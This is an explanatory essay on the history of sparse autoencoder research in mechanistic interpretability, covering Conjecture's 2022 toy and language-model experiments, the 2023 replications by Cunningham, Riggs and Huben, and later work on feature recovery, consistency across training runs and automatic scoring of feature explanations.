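# Replicating Conjecture's sparse coding results on small transformer activations

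## Conjecture's experiments, December 2022 to April 2023

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internal parts of trained neural networks to learn what the networks compute. One of their methods, sparse coding, describes each internal state of a network as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture published early experiments with a very simple version of the method, the sparse autoencoder. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, with Robert Huben, reproduced those experiments in June 2023 on artificial data and a small language model, then moved on to larger models. Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard tool of the field.

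### Superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Two kinds of activation vector matter here, both found in the transformer, the design behind most language models. The residual stream is a vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP activations are the outputs of its neurons after a non-linear function.

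Reading an activation vector one neuron at a time, in what researchers call the neuron basis, works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. (A monosemantic neuron responds to one.) In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) name superposition as one hypothesised cause. The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they could represent more features than they had dimensions.

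Such a network gives its features overlapping directions instead of one neuron each. For example, two coordinates can represent three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with the first pointing right. All three features affect the horizontal coordinate, but as long as only one is active at a time, the vector still shows which one it is. Features that are active together interfere with each other, so superposition is useful mainly when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

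If this is how language models work, a monosemantic description needs more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. Many familiar techniques, such as principal component analysis, find at most N directions in an N-dimensional space. With more than N directions, infinitely many combinations of them add up to the same vector. Sparse coding chooses among these combinations by preferring those that use few directions.

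### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) uses a version whose input is an activation vector x of h numbers. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a list c of J non-negative activations, one per hidden unit. The decoder multiplies each activation by its unit's direction and adds up the results. The J directions are the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and J is the dictionary's size. A dictionary feature is one of these directions, together with the strength at which it is active on a given token.

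```
c              = ReLU(Wx + b)
reconstruction = Dc
loss           = ‖x − Dc‖² / h  +  α · (sum of the entries of c) / J
```

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by the L1 coefficient α. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every input over hundreds of hidden units. The penalty grows with the total activation, so it favors reconstructions from a few well-chosen directions. Each column of D must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the activations tiny and the directions long, and the penalty would have no effect. The true features do not appear in the loss, so the SAE finds them only if they reconstruct the data accurately with little total activation.

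Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active features. The L1 penalty is a substitute that gradient descent can optimise, but it also makes the SAE's outputs too small. Suppose an SAE has a single feature that should reconstruct the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the size of the output g, or (2 − g)² + g. The correct output, g = 2, gives a loss of 2. The slope of the loss, −2(2 − g) + 1, is zero at g = 1.5, where the loss is only 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. If the penalty has a coefficient α, the best output is α/2 below the target, or zero if the target is smaller than α/2.

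In a later review of the report, Sharkey raised this systematic undershooting as one of several problems that SAEs still had. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) recounts how other researchers changed the design because of it. Gated SAEs determine whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, and top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

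### Recovering known features

Sharkey and colleagues first tried the SAE on toy data with known features, which were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of 5 features on average, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To imitate real data, they made some features much more common than others, with probabilities that fell exponentially with the feature's index, and used a random covariance matrix to correlate the activations. A reader pointed out, and the team agreed, that this procedure correlates only the features' probabilities, and that once those are fixed, the presence of one feature carries no information about the presence of another.

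They needed to score the result with a measure that ignores the order of features in the dictionary. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The maximum cosine similarity (MCS) of a feature is its cosine similarity to the closest feature in another dictionary. The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average MCS over all features in a dictionary.

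Suppose the smaller dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the larger one contains (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first feature in the smaller dictionary has similarities of 1, 0.6 and −0.8 with the three features in the larger one, so its MCS is 1. The second has similarities of 0, 0.8 and 0.6, so its MCS is 0.8. The MMCS is the mean of these two scores, 0.9. The MMCS depends on which dictionary we start from. If we start from the larger one, the scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the MMCS is 0.8. An MMCS of 0.7 could mean that every feature is roughly right, or that some are exactly right and others are missing. The MMCS also doesn't account for duplicate features within a dictionary.

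On the toy data, the SAE recovered the ground-truth features almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find directions that reconstructed the data well but had little to do with those that generated it. Recovery held for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to about 0.3. When the coefficient was too low, the SAE still reconstructed the data well but failed to recover the features, so low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. Recovery also held for dictionaries from 1 to 8 times the true size, though it declined slowly as they grew. Larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, at least partly because the loss divided the L1 term by dictionary size.

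### Checks that need no ground truth

The true features of a language model and their number are unknown, so an SAE's learned features can't be compared with them. The report therefore proposed three signs that an SAE has the right size and L1 coefficient, and tested each on the toy data first.

- **Dead features.** These are hidden units that have stopped activating, here for 500 training batches in a row. They almost never appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the true number of features. They began to appear when the dictionary grew too big or the penalty too strong. The largest dictionary without dead features, at the strongest penalty that still produced none, had exactly the true size and a coefficient of 0.177, inside the good range.
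- **Loss plateaus.** As the L1 coefficient rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly flat for a while and then jumps. The L1 term has a flat stretch too. Where the two overlapped, recovery was high.
- **Agreement with larger dictionaries.** Train SAEs of many sizes and compute the MMCS between each dictionary and the ones larger than it. Agreement should peak when the smaller of the two has the right size.

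The third check assumes that there is only one correct dictionary but many incorrect ones, so two SAEs that have both found the true features must agree. If one is too small, it will hold blends of features, or only the common ones, and agreement should drop. If one has the right size and the other is too large, the surplus units die or duplicate existing features, and they don't lower the MCS because it takes a maximum. If both are too large, there is no reason to expect their surplus units to resemble each other, and agreement drops again.

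The toy results broadly supported this, although in the report's plot, agreement seems to be highest for dictionaries of half the true size. That makes sense if SAEs learn the most common features first, because a small dictionary of those features will agree with any larger one that also contains them. Agreement would then be much stronger evidence that the shared features are real than that the dictionary is complete.

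### Two small language models

Conjecture then trained a transformer on the Wikipedia part of the Pile, a large text collection. The model had six layers, 31 million parameters and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. Conjecture ran SAEs on the model's MLP activations, which were 1,024 numbers wide, and looked for the same three signs.

None of these measures behaved as they had on the toy data. Even the largest dictionaries, with 102,400 entries, had no dead features. The MMCS between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so SAEs of different sizes mostly found different features. The loss plots showed a sharp drop at around 1,024 features and a flat region at around 32,000, but no peak that could be used to identify a dictionary size.

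Taken at face value, the absence of dead features meant that even 102,400 directions were too few. The report called this "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model of width 256 had more than 100,000 features, or over 400 per residual dimension. It also raised the concern that the method might take more compute than training the model. Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific figure because many people read too much into it despite its caveats. The inference was fragile because, as the report acknowledged, noise in the data or stopping training too early might also have kept hidden units alive. The researchers also suspected their toy data, which had only twice as many features as dimensions and whose feature directions could have negative entries, whereas MLP activations are mostly positive. Another possibility was that language models have no consistent feature directions.

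Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023) followed with *Minor sparse coding update* at the end of April 2023, covering work done mainly in January and February. In its slides, the toy data had eight times as many features as dimensions, and feature frequencies followed a power law. The language model still had six layers, but its residual stream was now only 16 wide and its MLPs 64 wide. The SAEs took the third layer's MLP activations as input. The plots for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike than in the first report. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge suspected that the SAEs in that report had been severely undertrained.

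They estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. The slides include labels for a random sample of 31 features, based on the text that activated each one most. Many are narrow and clear, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr"; Greek letters; the 9 in years of the form 19xx; decimal points in inequalities; and patients and other individuals in a medical context. Six are labelled "polysemantic", some with a question mark. One of these responds to equations and to fragments of brain anatomy terms, and another possibly does nothing. A few more have two-part labels that look polysemantic too, such as "rational" together with "terrorist", or August and March together with "section". That leaves roughly 20 of the 31, or two thirds, with clear labels, which is consistent with 600 easily labelled features out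 of a total under 1,024.

The sample lacks a baseline comparison. The slides leave it to future work to show that the features are more monosemantic than individual neurons or random directions. Without that comparison, the labels show that an SAE can produce readable features on a tiny model, but not how much of the readability is due to the SAE.

### Features that occur together

The toy result itself is also open to doubt, because the L1 penalty favours a dictionary that merges two features if they often occur together. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active with strength 1. If the dictionary holds them separately, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it holds one direction halfway between them, a single activation of √2, about 1.41, rebuilds the same vector exactly. The only thing that offsets this preference for merging is how often each feature occurs alone.

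Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* that this happens in practice. Their data had two sets of two features, comparable to two colours and two shapes, and each data point combined one from each set. A small network stored the four features in two dimensions. SAEs meant to recover them learned the pairs instead, the equivalent of "green circle", and changing the learning rate or the L1 coefficient did not reliably fix this. The pairs are arguably the natural units in such data, so they also tried letting 75% of the data points contain just one feature. More SAEs then found the true features, but still not reliably.

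This setting is unusually hard. With two sets of two, there are four features and four pairs, so each pair is half as common as each feature. With two sets of ten, there would be 20 features and 100 pairs, and each pair would be rare. According to the post, SAEs should find the true features in larger settings like that. Riggs replied that Sharkey's experiment had already tried something similar with far more features and dimensions, and that some hyperparameters had given perfect recovery. This is a fair answer to the general worry, but one of the post's authors pointed out that it doesn't cover a few features that almost always appear together inside a large dataset, because they would barely affect an MMCS averaged over 512 features. Riggs agreed that someone would have to build such correlations in by hand. The 2022 data did not contain them, because its features had correlated probabilities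 but were otherwise independent.

Such cases are common in language because concepts form hierarchies. Every dog, for example, is an animal. On text about dogs, an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by folding the "animal" direction into its "dog" feature, leaving one feature for dogs and another for animals other than dogs. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption and reports it in SAEs trained on real language models, using the task of identifying a token's first letter, where the correct answer is known. Features that looked monosemantic failed to activate on some tokens where they should have, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not fix this. Judging a feature by its strongest examples, as in the April slides, does not reveal these gaps.

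*HiPACE* (2026) treats a related failure, in which a shared "fruit" direction replaces separate "apple" and "pear" directions, and derives when this gives a lower loss. In its idealised model, this happens once the penalty reaches s²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of child concepts active at once and s is the size of what distinguishes each child from the parent. A weaker penalty is therefore enough to erase smaller differences between the children.

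*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that the reconstruction term, even without the penalty, makes an SAE merge correlated features when its dictionary is smaller than the number of true features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found the same kind of mixing in SAEs that set the average number of active features directly, when that number was too low. In a test with five correlated features, two active on average, an SAE allowed an average of 2 active features recovered all five. An SAE allowed 1.8 moved away from the true features even when training started from them. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 active on average, the SAE was limited to 5. It reached an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training favored the wrong dictionary. On two language models, SAEs detected known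 concepts best at around 200 active features per token, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100.

Later work casts some doubt on how far the 2022 recovery result extends, even where features do not occur together. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note that earlier tests, including Sharkey's, used only about twice as many features as dimensions. They tested 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them and three other modern designs recovered almost none. With realistic, unequal frequencies, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, although every design explained about 71% of the variance. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark of 16,384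 known features with correlations and hierarchies, and no SAE design they tried performed perfectly.

The test closest to Conjecture's design gave the worst result. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to 8 active on average. None recovered all the features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical true feature had a best match of only 0.5 to 0.7, and the SAEs used at least ten times too many hidden units per input. Making some features depend on others made little difference, so co-occurrence did not explain the failure.

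The penalty may account for some of the difference. Converted to Plascencia's loss, the range that worked in 2022 is about 0.0075 to 0.075, and the largest value in the 2026 grid was 0.01. The 2022 report also associated far too many active units with a coefficient that is too low. However, Plascencia's matches were best at 0.003 and worse at 0.01, which would be unexpected if the penalty were merely too weak. A run at 0.03 or 0.1 on the same data would help to settle this.

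## The June 2023 replications

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so anyone who wanted to check or extend the 2022 experiments had to rebuild them. Cunningham and Riggs rebuilt the toy-data experiments and published their code on 2 June 2023 with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They plotted the MMCS with the ground-truth features, the number of dead features, and the MMCS between each dictionary and larger ones. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the work. These replications make a programming error an unlikely explanation for the toy result. But Cunningham and Riggs followed Conjecture's design, with Sharkey answering questions, so they did not test the design's assumptions about the data.

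### A transformer with 128 neurons per layer

Two weeks later, on 16 June, Cunningham and Riggs reported results from a small language model they had trained with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact code for GPT-style transformers. The model was twice as wide as the one in Conjecture's April slides, with 6 layers, a residual stream 32 wide, MLPs with 128 neurons, and 4 attention heads of dimension 8. After about nine hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, it reached a loss of 5.13 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This is weak for a language model, equivalent on average to choosing the next token from about 169 equally likely ones (e^5.13 ≈ 169). The SAEs took the MLP activations of layer 2 as input.

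Cunningham and Riggs also explained why, in Conjecture's plots of the L1 coefficient α against dictionary size, the line where the penalty became too strong ran diagonally. The loss divided the L1 term by the dictionary size J, so the effective penalty was α/J. An effective penalty of 0.001 required a coefficient of 0.512 at size 512 and 4.096 at size 4,096, so settings with equal penalties lay on a diagonal. When Cunningham and Riggs removed the division, the lines became vertical, and one coefficient worked for a broad range of sizes.

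In a later review, Sharkey called the division "pretty silly of me". Sharkey had wanted to keep the penalty per dictionary element roughly constant. But the number of features present in an input depends on the data, so the total activation need not grow with the dictionary, and dividing it by J only weakens the penalty. Sharkey, writing from memory, credited "Logan Smith", presumably Riggs, with noticing the mistake. The June write-up does not identify who noticed it, but includes a diagram by Huben illustrating the point.

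### Two clusters of features

As dictionaries grew, their average agreement with larger ones fell. To see why, Cunningham and Riggs looked at the MCS scores of individual features and found two clusters, one near 1 and one between about 0.25 and 0.4. In a dictionary of 512, most features had nearly identical counterparts in larger dictionaries. This meant that more than 256 directions recurred in a 128-dimensional space, where principal component analysis (PCA) could produce at most 128. In a dictionary of 2,048, most features had no such counterpart in the dictionary of 4,096, but the number that did was higher than in the dictionary of 512.

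In *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (22 June 2023), Huben examined the clusters more closely. The data came from six SAEs with an L1 coefficient of 0.001, different random starting weights and dictionary sizes from 256 to 8,192. At size 256, more than 90% of features had a high MCS, and only 7 scored below 0.5. At size 4,096, less than 25% had a high MCS. The number of high-MCS features still grew between these two sizes, but less than fivefold, while the dictionary grew 16-fold.

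Huben compared the 1,024-feature dictionary with dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features. Most of its features scored near 0.3 in both comparisons or near 1 in both, so a feature that recurred in one larger dictionary usually recurred in the other.

Unrelated directions would fall in the lower cluster. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.088 for n = 128. The MCS is the largest of M such values, so the probability that it is at most x is F(x)^M, where F(x) is the probability that a single cosine is at most x. With M = 8,192, the largest value averages about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.33. A score of 0.9 would be ten standard deviations above zero, so chance can't account for the upper cluster.

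Huben checked this against simulated random dictionaries, using only scores below 0.5. The comparison used the earthmover distance, the least shifting needed to turn one histogram into another. The distances between learned and random scores were within a factor of two of the distances between two random sets. Doubling the size of the larger random dictionary changed the histogram much more. The fit was less close for the 512-feature dictionary.

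The same arithmetic suggests another reading of Conjecture's first language model result, where the MMCS never rose above about 0.4. The MLP activations in that experiment had 1,024 dimensions, so the best random match would score about 0.13. If the scores also formed two clusters, an MMCS of 0.4 would mean that roughly 30% of the features had close counterparts, because 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.13 is about 0.39.

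### Neurons, training time and readable examples

Cunningham and Riggs also asked whether each feature relied on only a few neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave some reason to expect this, because the non-linearity can filter out interference when each feature uses few neurons. Cunningham and Riggs measured the effective number of neurons per feature with the Simpson diversity index, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is neuron i's share of the feature's summed absolute weights. The index is 1 if all the weight is on a single neuron and 128 if it is spread evenly across all 128 neurons.

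High-MCS features averaged 85, low-MCS features 83 and random vectors 82. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so a random vector should score about 128 × 2/π, or 81.5, which agrees with the measured figure. Apart from two outliers, the learned features were as spread out as random directions, contrary to the expectation from toy models, so the SAEs had not simply rediscovered individual neurons.

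Conjecture had suspected that its SAEs were undertrained, and the replication gave mixed evidence on this. With more training, the number of features with an MCS above 0.9 rose significantly, but the MMCS rose so slowly that full convergence looked doubtful. Cunningham and Riggs suggested freezing the features that had converged and perturbing the rest.

Later experiments confirm that learning features takes far more data than learning to reconstruct activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 28% of the features in an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty closely matched a reference feature. At 50 million tokens,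 47% did. For a top-k SAE, the share rose from 2% to 29% over the same range. Even these figures may be generous, because the SAEs may have started from the same weights as the reference. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper gives as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

More training may not remove the disagreement entirely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the share of top-k features that almost never reappeared in other runs fell early in training, then levelled off and was about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

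The text that most strongly activated the June features often had a clear theme. One feature, chosen from the six with the highest MCS, responded to letters used as variables in equations. Cunningham and Riggs said they could conclude nothing significant from such examples without comparing the features with neurons, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), and looking beyond the strongest activations. They planned to do this with automated interpretation and asked for a few thousand dollars to fund it.

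### Real features that do not recur

Huben speculated that high-MCS features were the "real" ones and left open whether the others were dead, fitting noise, or meaningful but missing from the larger dictionary. The comparison with random vectors can't distinguish these explanations, because a meaningful feature with no close match in the other dictionary would score as low as a meaningless one. Cunningham and Riggs had already noted that many of the unmatched features at size 2,048 never activated, which is some evidence for dead features.

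Unmatched features can be meaningful. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) added features from a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small one at a time to a 768-feature dictionary. Of the 657 features with an MCS of 0.7 or less, 628 lowered the reconstruction error. Adding all 657 together cut it by almost 10%. Most of the better-matched features raised the error, because the smaller SAE already represented their information, so adding them counted it twice. One of the new features responded to "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note".

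However, this comparison runs in the opposite direction from Huben's. A dictionary of 768 features has to leave out some that a dictionary of 1,536 can include, but Huben's unmatched features came from the smaller dictionary and were missing from a larger one that had more room for them.

SAEs of equal size avoid this problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on an MLP in the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and the similarities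 again formed a high and a low cluster. With nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

Features found in only one run tended to be harder to interpret, but some were clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. So an interpretable feature can appear in one training run but not in another.

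Those were top-k SAEs, whereas the June replication used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, a design that Paulo and Belrose found more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. In top-k SAEs with 64 active features, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. In ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and similar sparsity, these figures were 81% and 0.3%. The ReLU SAEs had worse reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

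Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. Their top-k SAEs were among the most consistent, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired features, and the ReLU and L1 design did worse. The measure may explain part of the difference, because their ReLU SAEs had more features that rarely activated, and these lower an average over the whole dictionary. In the top-k SAE, too, the rarest features had an average similarity of only 0.51, against 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings to maximise agreement, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical SAE would show.

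The number of active features also has a large effect on how many features recur across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M. About 64% of features recurred in all three runs when 64 were active at a time, 56% with 128 active, and 3% with 256 active. Even among live features, only 16% recurred with 256 active, so dead features explain only part of the drop. The activations of features matched by direction had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with almost none for the second-best matches.

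### A shared region with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues propose an explanation that Huben did not list. Two SAEs may cover the same region of activation space but divide it along different directions. In their experiments, individual unstable features did not recur from run to run, but the subspace they occupied together was similar.

A toy dataset shows how this can happen. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With 20 directions crowded into two dimensions, many different sets of directions describe the data about equally well.

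This does not seem to be what happened in June 2023. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, which in Huben's case would be about 77 of 128. Random directions in 77 dimensions have larger cosines, so the lower cluster would have peaked at about 0.4 instead of 0.33. Huben's scores matched random directions in the full space, as expected of units that had barely moved from their random starting weights. Together with the many features that never activated, this makes dead features the most likely explanation for most of the lower cluster. Counting how often each unmatched feature activated would have shown whether this explanation was correct.

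Disagreement can also be milder. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) applied the June test to a transformer for molecules, comparing dictionaries 8 and 16 times as wide as the activations. In the first layer, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had an MCS above 0.9. In deeper layers, only 55–65% did, but the average MCS was still about 0.90. The remaining features must therefore have averaged at least 0.7, so most were near misses rather than random matches like those in Huben's lower cluster.

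The SAE's encoder has to find the right combination of features in one step, which causes some of the disagreement and is part of why features fail to recur. In *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), solving for the best combination separately for each input made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs.

### Recurring features that are not real

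Two SAEs could also make the opposite error and agree on a direction that the model does not use. In the synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, though, agreement between SAEs understated how well they had recovered the true features. When the dictionary had twice as many features as the data, the SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. When it had a tenth as many, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.

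These tests did not include features that tend to occur together, which is where false agreement is most likely. SAEs trained with the same loss are all biased toward merging such features, so two runs could easily learn the same wrong features and have an MCS near 1.

Recurrence does at least depend on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well on that model. By this test, recurrence is better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a high-scoring explanation is.

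It is weaker evidence that the feature is a basic unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also suggest that a larger SAE may learn combinations such as "blue square" where a smaller one has separate colour and shape features.

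If the colour and shape directions were perpendicular and equally strong, each separate feature would have an MCS of 1/√2, or about 0.71, against the larger dictionary. The June histograms had peaks only near 0.3 and 1, so switching from parts to combinations was probably uncommon between those sizes. But a "blue square" feature learned by both dictionaries would have scored 1 and counted as recurring.

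## Features found in Pythia-70M and how they were scored

In July 2023, the group moved from its own transformer to EleutherAI's Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The model has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, with a residual stream 512 wide and 2,048 neurons per MLP. Its perplexity is 25 on the Pile, compared with 169 for the June model on OpenWebText.

Riggs published the first results on 5 July in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE took the MLP activations of layer 2 as input, and Riggs estimated that it had learned more than 600 features out of perhaps 8,000 to 16,000 learnable ones. The 600 appear to be features with a high MCS between two separately trained dictionaries. Riggs examined only the top 70, for about two minutes each. Features looked more polysemantic as the MCS fell, so the findings for the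 top 70 may not apply to the other 530 or more.

Most low-MCS features were dead, activating fewer than 10 times, and usually never, in the 500,000 tokens that Riggs ran. Some were not dead. For example, removing one low-MCS feature affected only predictions right after "rom", such as "berg" and "eters". After training dictionaries on more data, Riggs found more features that seemed meaningful but were missing from a second dictionary.

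### The dollar-sign feature

Riggs studied in detail one feature with an MCS of about 0.99. It activated most on mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language that puts a dollar sign before and after each formula. The feature was active on the opening sign but not the closing one.

Riggs also sampled text from every band of activation strength, not just the strongest. Most of it was still LaTeX. The dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff" activated the feature only weakly, at 0.14 compared with 5 for a strong example. This suggested that the feature distinguished mathematical dollar signs from monetary ones.

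Two further tests supported this idea. Riggs deleted the tokens before a dollar sign one at a time. Deleting the end of an earlier formula lowered the activation from 5 to 3.5, and deleting words such as "where" or "let" also lowered it. In invented sentences, the word "sold" sharply reduced the activation, and mathematical words raised it. Riggs then put each token in the vocabulary in front of " for all $". The tokens that raised the activation most were ends of LaTeX formulas. Only 97 tokens lowered it, and the strongest of these had more to do with money. When Riggs ran single tokens without context, most of the top results did not fit the idea, but such inputs are unlike normal text.

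The dollar-sign feature involves more than one neuron, so the SAE did not produce a clear feature simply by copying a clear neuron. On all ten of the feature's top examples, 60 neurons were above their own 80th percentile, but only 3 had an activation above 0.5. Riggs concluded that the feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, or possibly several hundred. For comparison, Riggs took a feature from a dictionary that seemed to have copied the neurons. That feature had a scaled weight of 2.9 on one neuron and no more than 0.04 on any other, and Riggs could not work out what it represented. One chosen pair is not enough to show that features are usually clearer than neurons, and Riggs noted that the model also has some meaningful monosemantic neurons.

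Riggs had good evidence of what activated the feature, but tests of its effect on the model's output mostly failed to show what the model used it for. Subtracting the feature from the MLP activations changed only the predictions of LaTeX-related tokens, but some became more likely and others less. The tokens whose scores changed most made no sense. The logit lens, which converts a direction into scores for output tokens, gave nothing meaningful for this feature or for the ten features with the highest MCS.

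### Clearer effects in the residual stream

Riggs next used the residual stream after layer 2, where the effects on the output were much clearer. This time Riggs counted more than 3,000 features. The examples came from a dictionary of about 2,000 features, so the count must come from the largest dictionary, which had about 4,000, or from several combined.

Most of these features responded to a single word or to related forms, such as "not" and "'t", and removing them changed the model's next-word predictions. Others depended on more context. One responded to posts from the website Stack Exchange, which start with "Q:" in the Pile, and deleting the "Q" greatly reduced its activation. Another responded to titles with capitalised words. Removing this feature lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4 in one example, making that token about 55 times less likely (e⁴ ≈ 55). The logit lens also worked,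 showing for example that a feature for the word "on" promoted continuations such as "behalf".

Labelling features by eye still left some doubt about what they represented. Riggs labelled one feature "[word] and [word]", and its direction promoted "alike" and "respectively". A reader suggested that the feature might respond only to the previous token being "and". Riggs mostly agreed, but pointed out that deleting the word before "and" sometimes also had a significant effect. Riggs also published these results quickly, before comparing the features with any baseline.

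### Scoring explanations automatically

Cunningham made that comparison on 17 July, using a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons. It replaces the human reader with two language models. Huben and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
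2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activation. Show 5 of them to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask for an explanation of when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of 10 new fragments, 5 from the top group and 5 chosen at random from those where the activation varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and real activations. This is the autointerpretation score.

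If fewer than 20 fragments show any variation, the procedure skips the feature. Average scores therefore leave out dead features, no matter how many a dictionary has.

One feature from an MLP dictionary scored 0.38 with the explanation "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". On the text "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99", its activations were about 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and 0 on the other 11 tokens. A simulator that followed the explanation literally would predict activity only on the dollar sign, and its predictions would have a correlation of 0.55 with the real activations. If the explanation had been "currency symbols", a simulator could have predicted equal activity on all three signs, which would give a correlation of 0.98. A low score can therefore mean that GPT-4 explained a clear feature badly.

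Later work by EleutherAI suggests that this is a general problem. Explanations based only on the strongest examples, as in 2023, scored worse than those based on examples from the whole activation range. EleutherAI also found that broad explanations get correlation scores that are too high. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that names only the word "stop" can still score well, because the test fragments may contain few other uses of the word.

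### MLP features compared with neurons and other directions

Cunningham compared the learned features with individual neurons, random directions, and directions from PCA and ICA, scoring between 40 and 150 features per method. In the layer 1 MLP, the learned features scored higher than all the others, and PCA and ICA did no better than neurons. Cunningham scored PCA directions from the top of the list. Only about the first 30 of the 2,048 tended to be highly interpretable, so a random sample would probably have scored lower.

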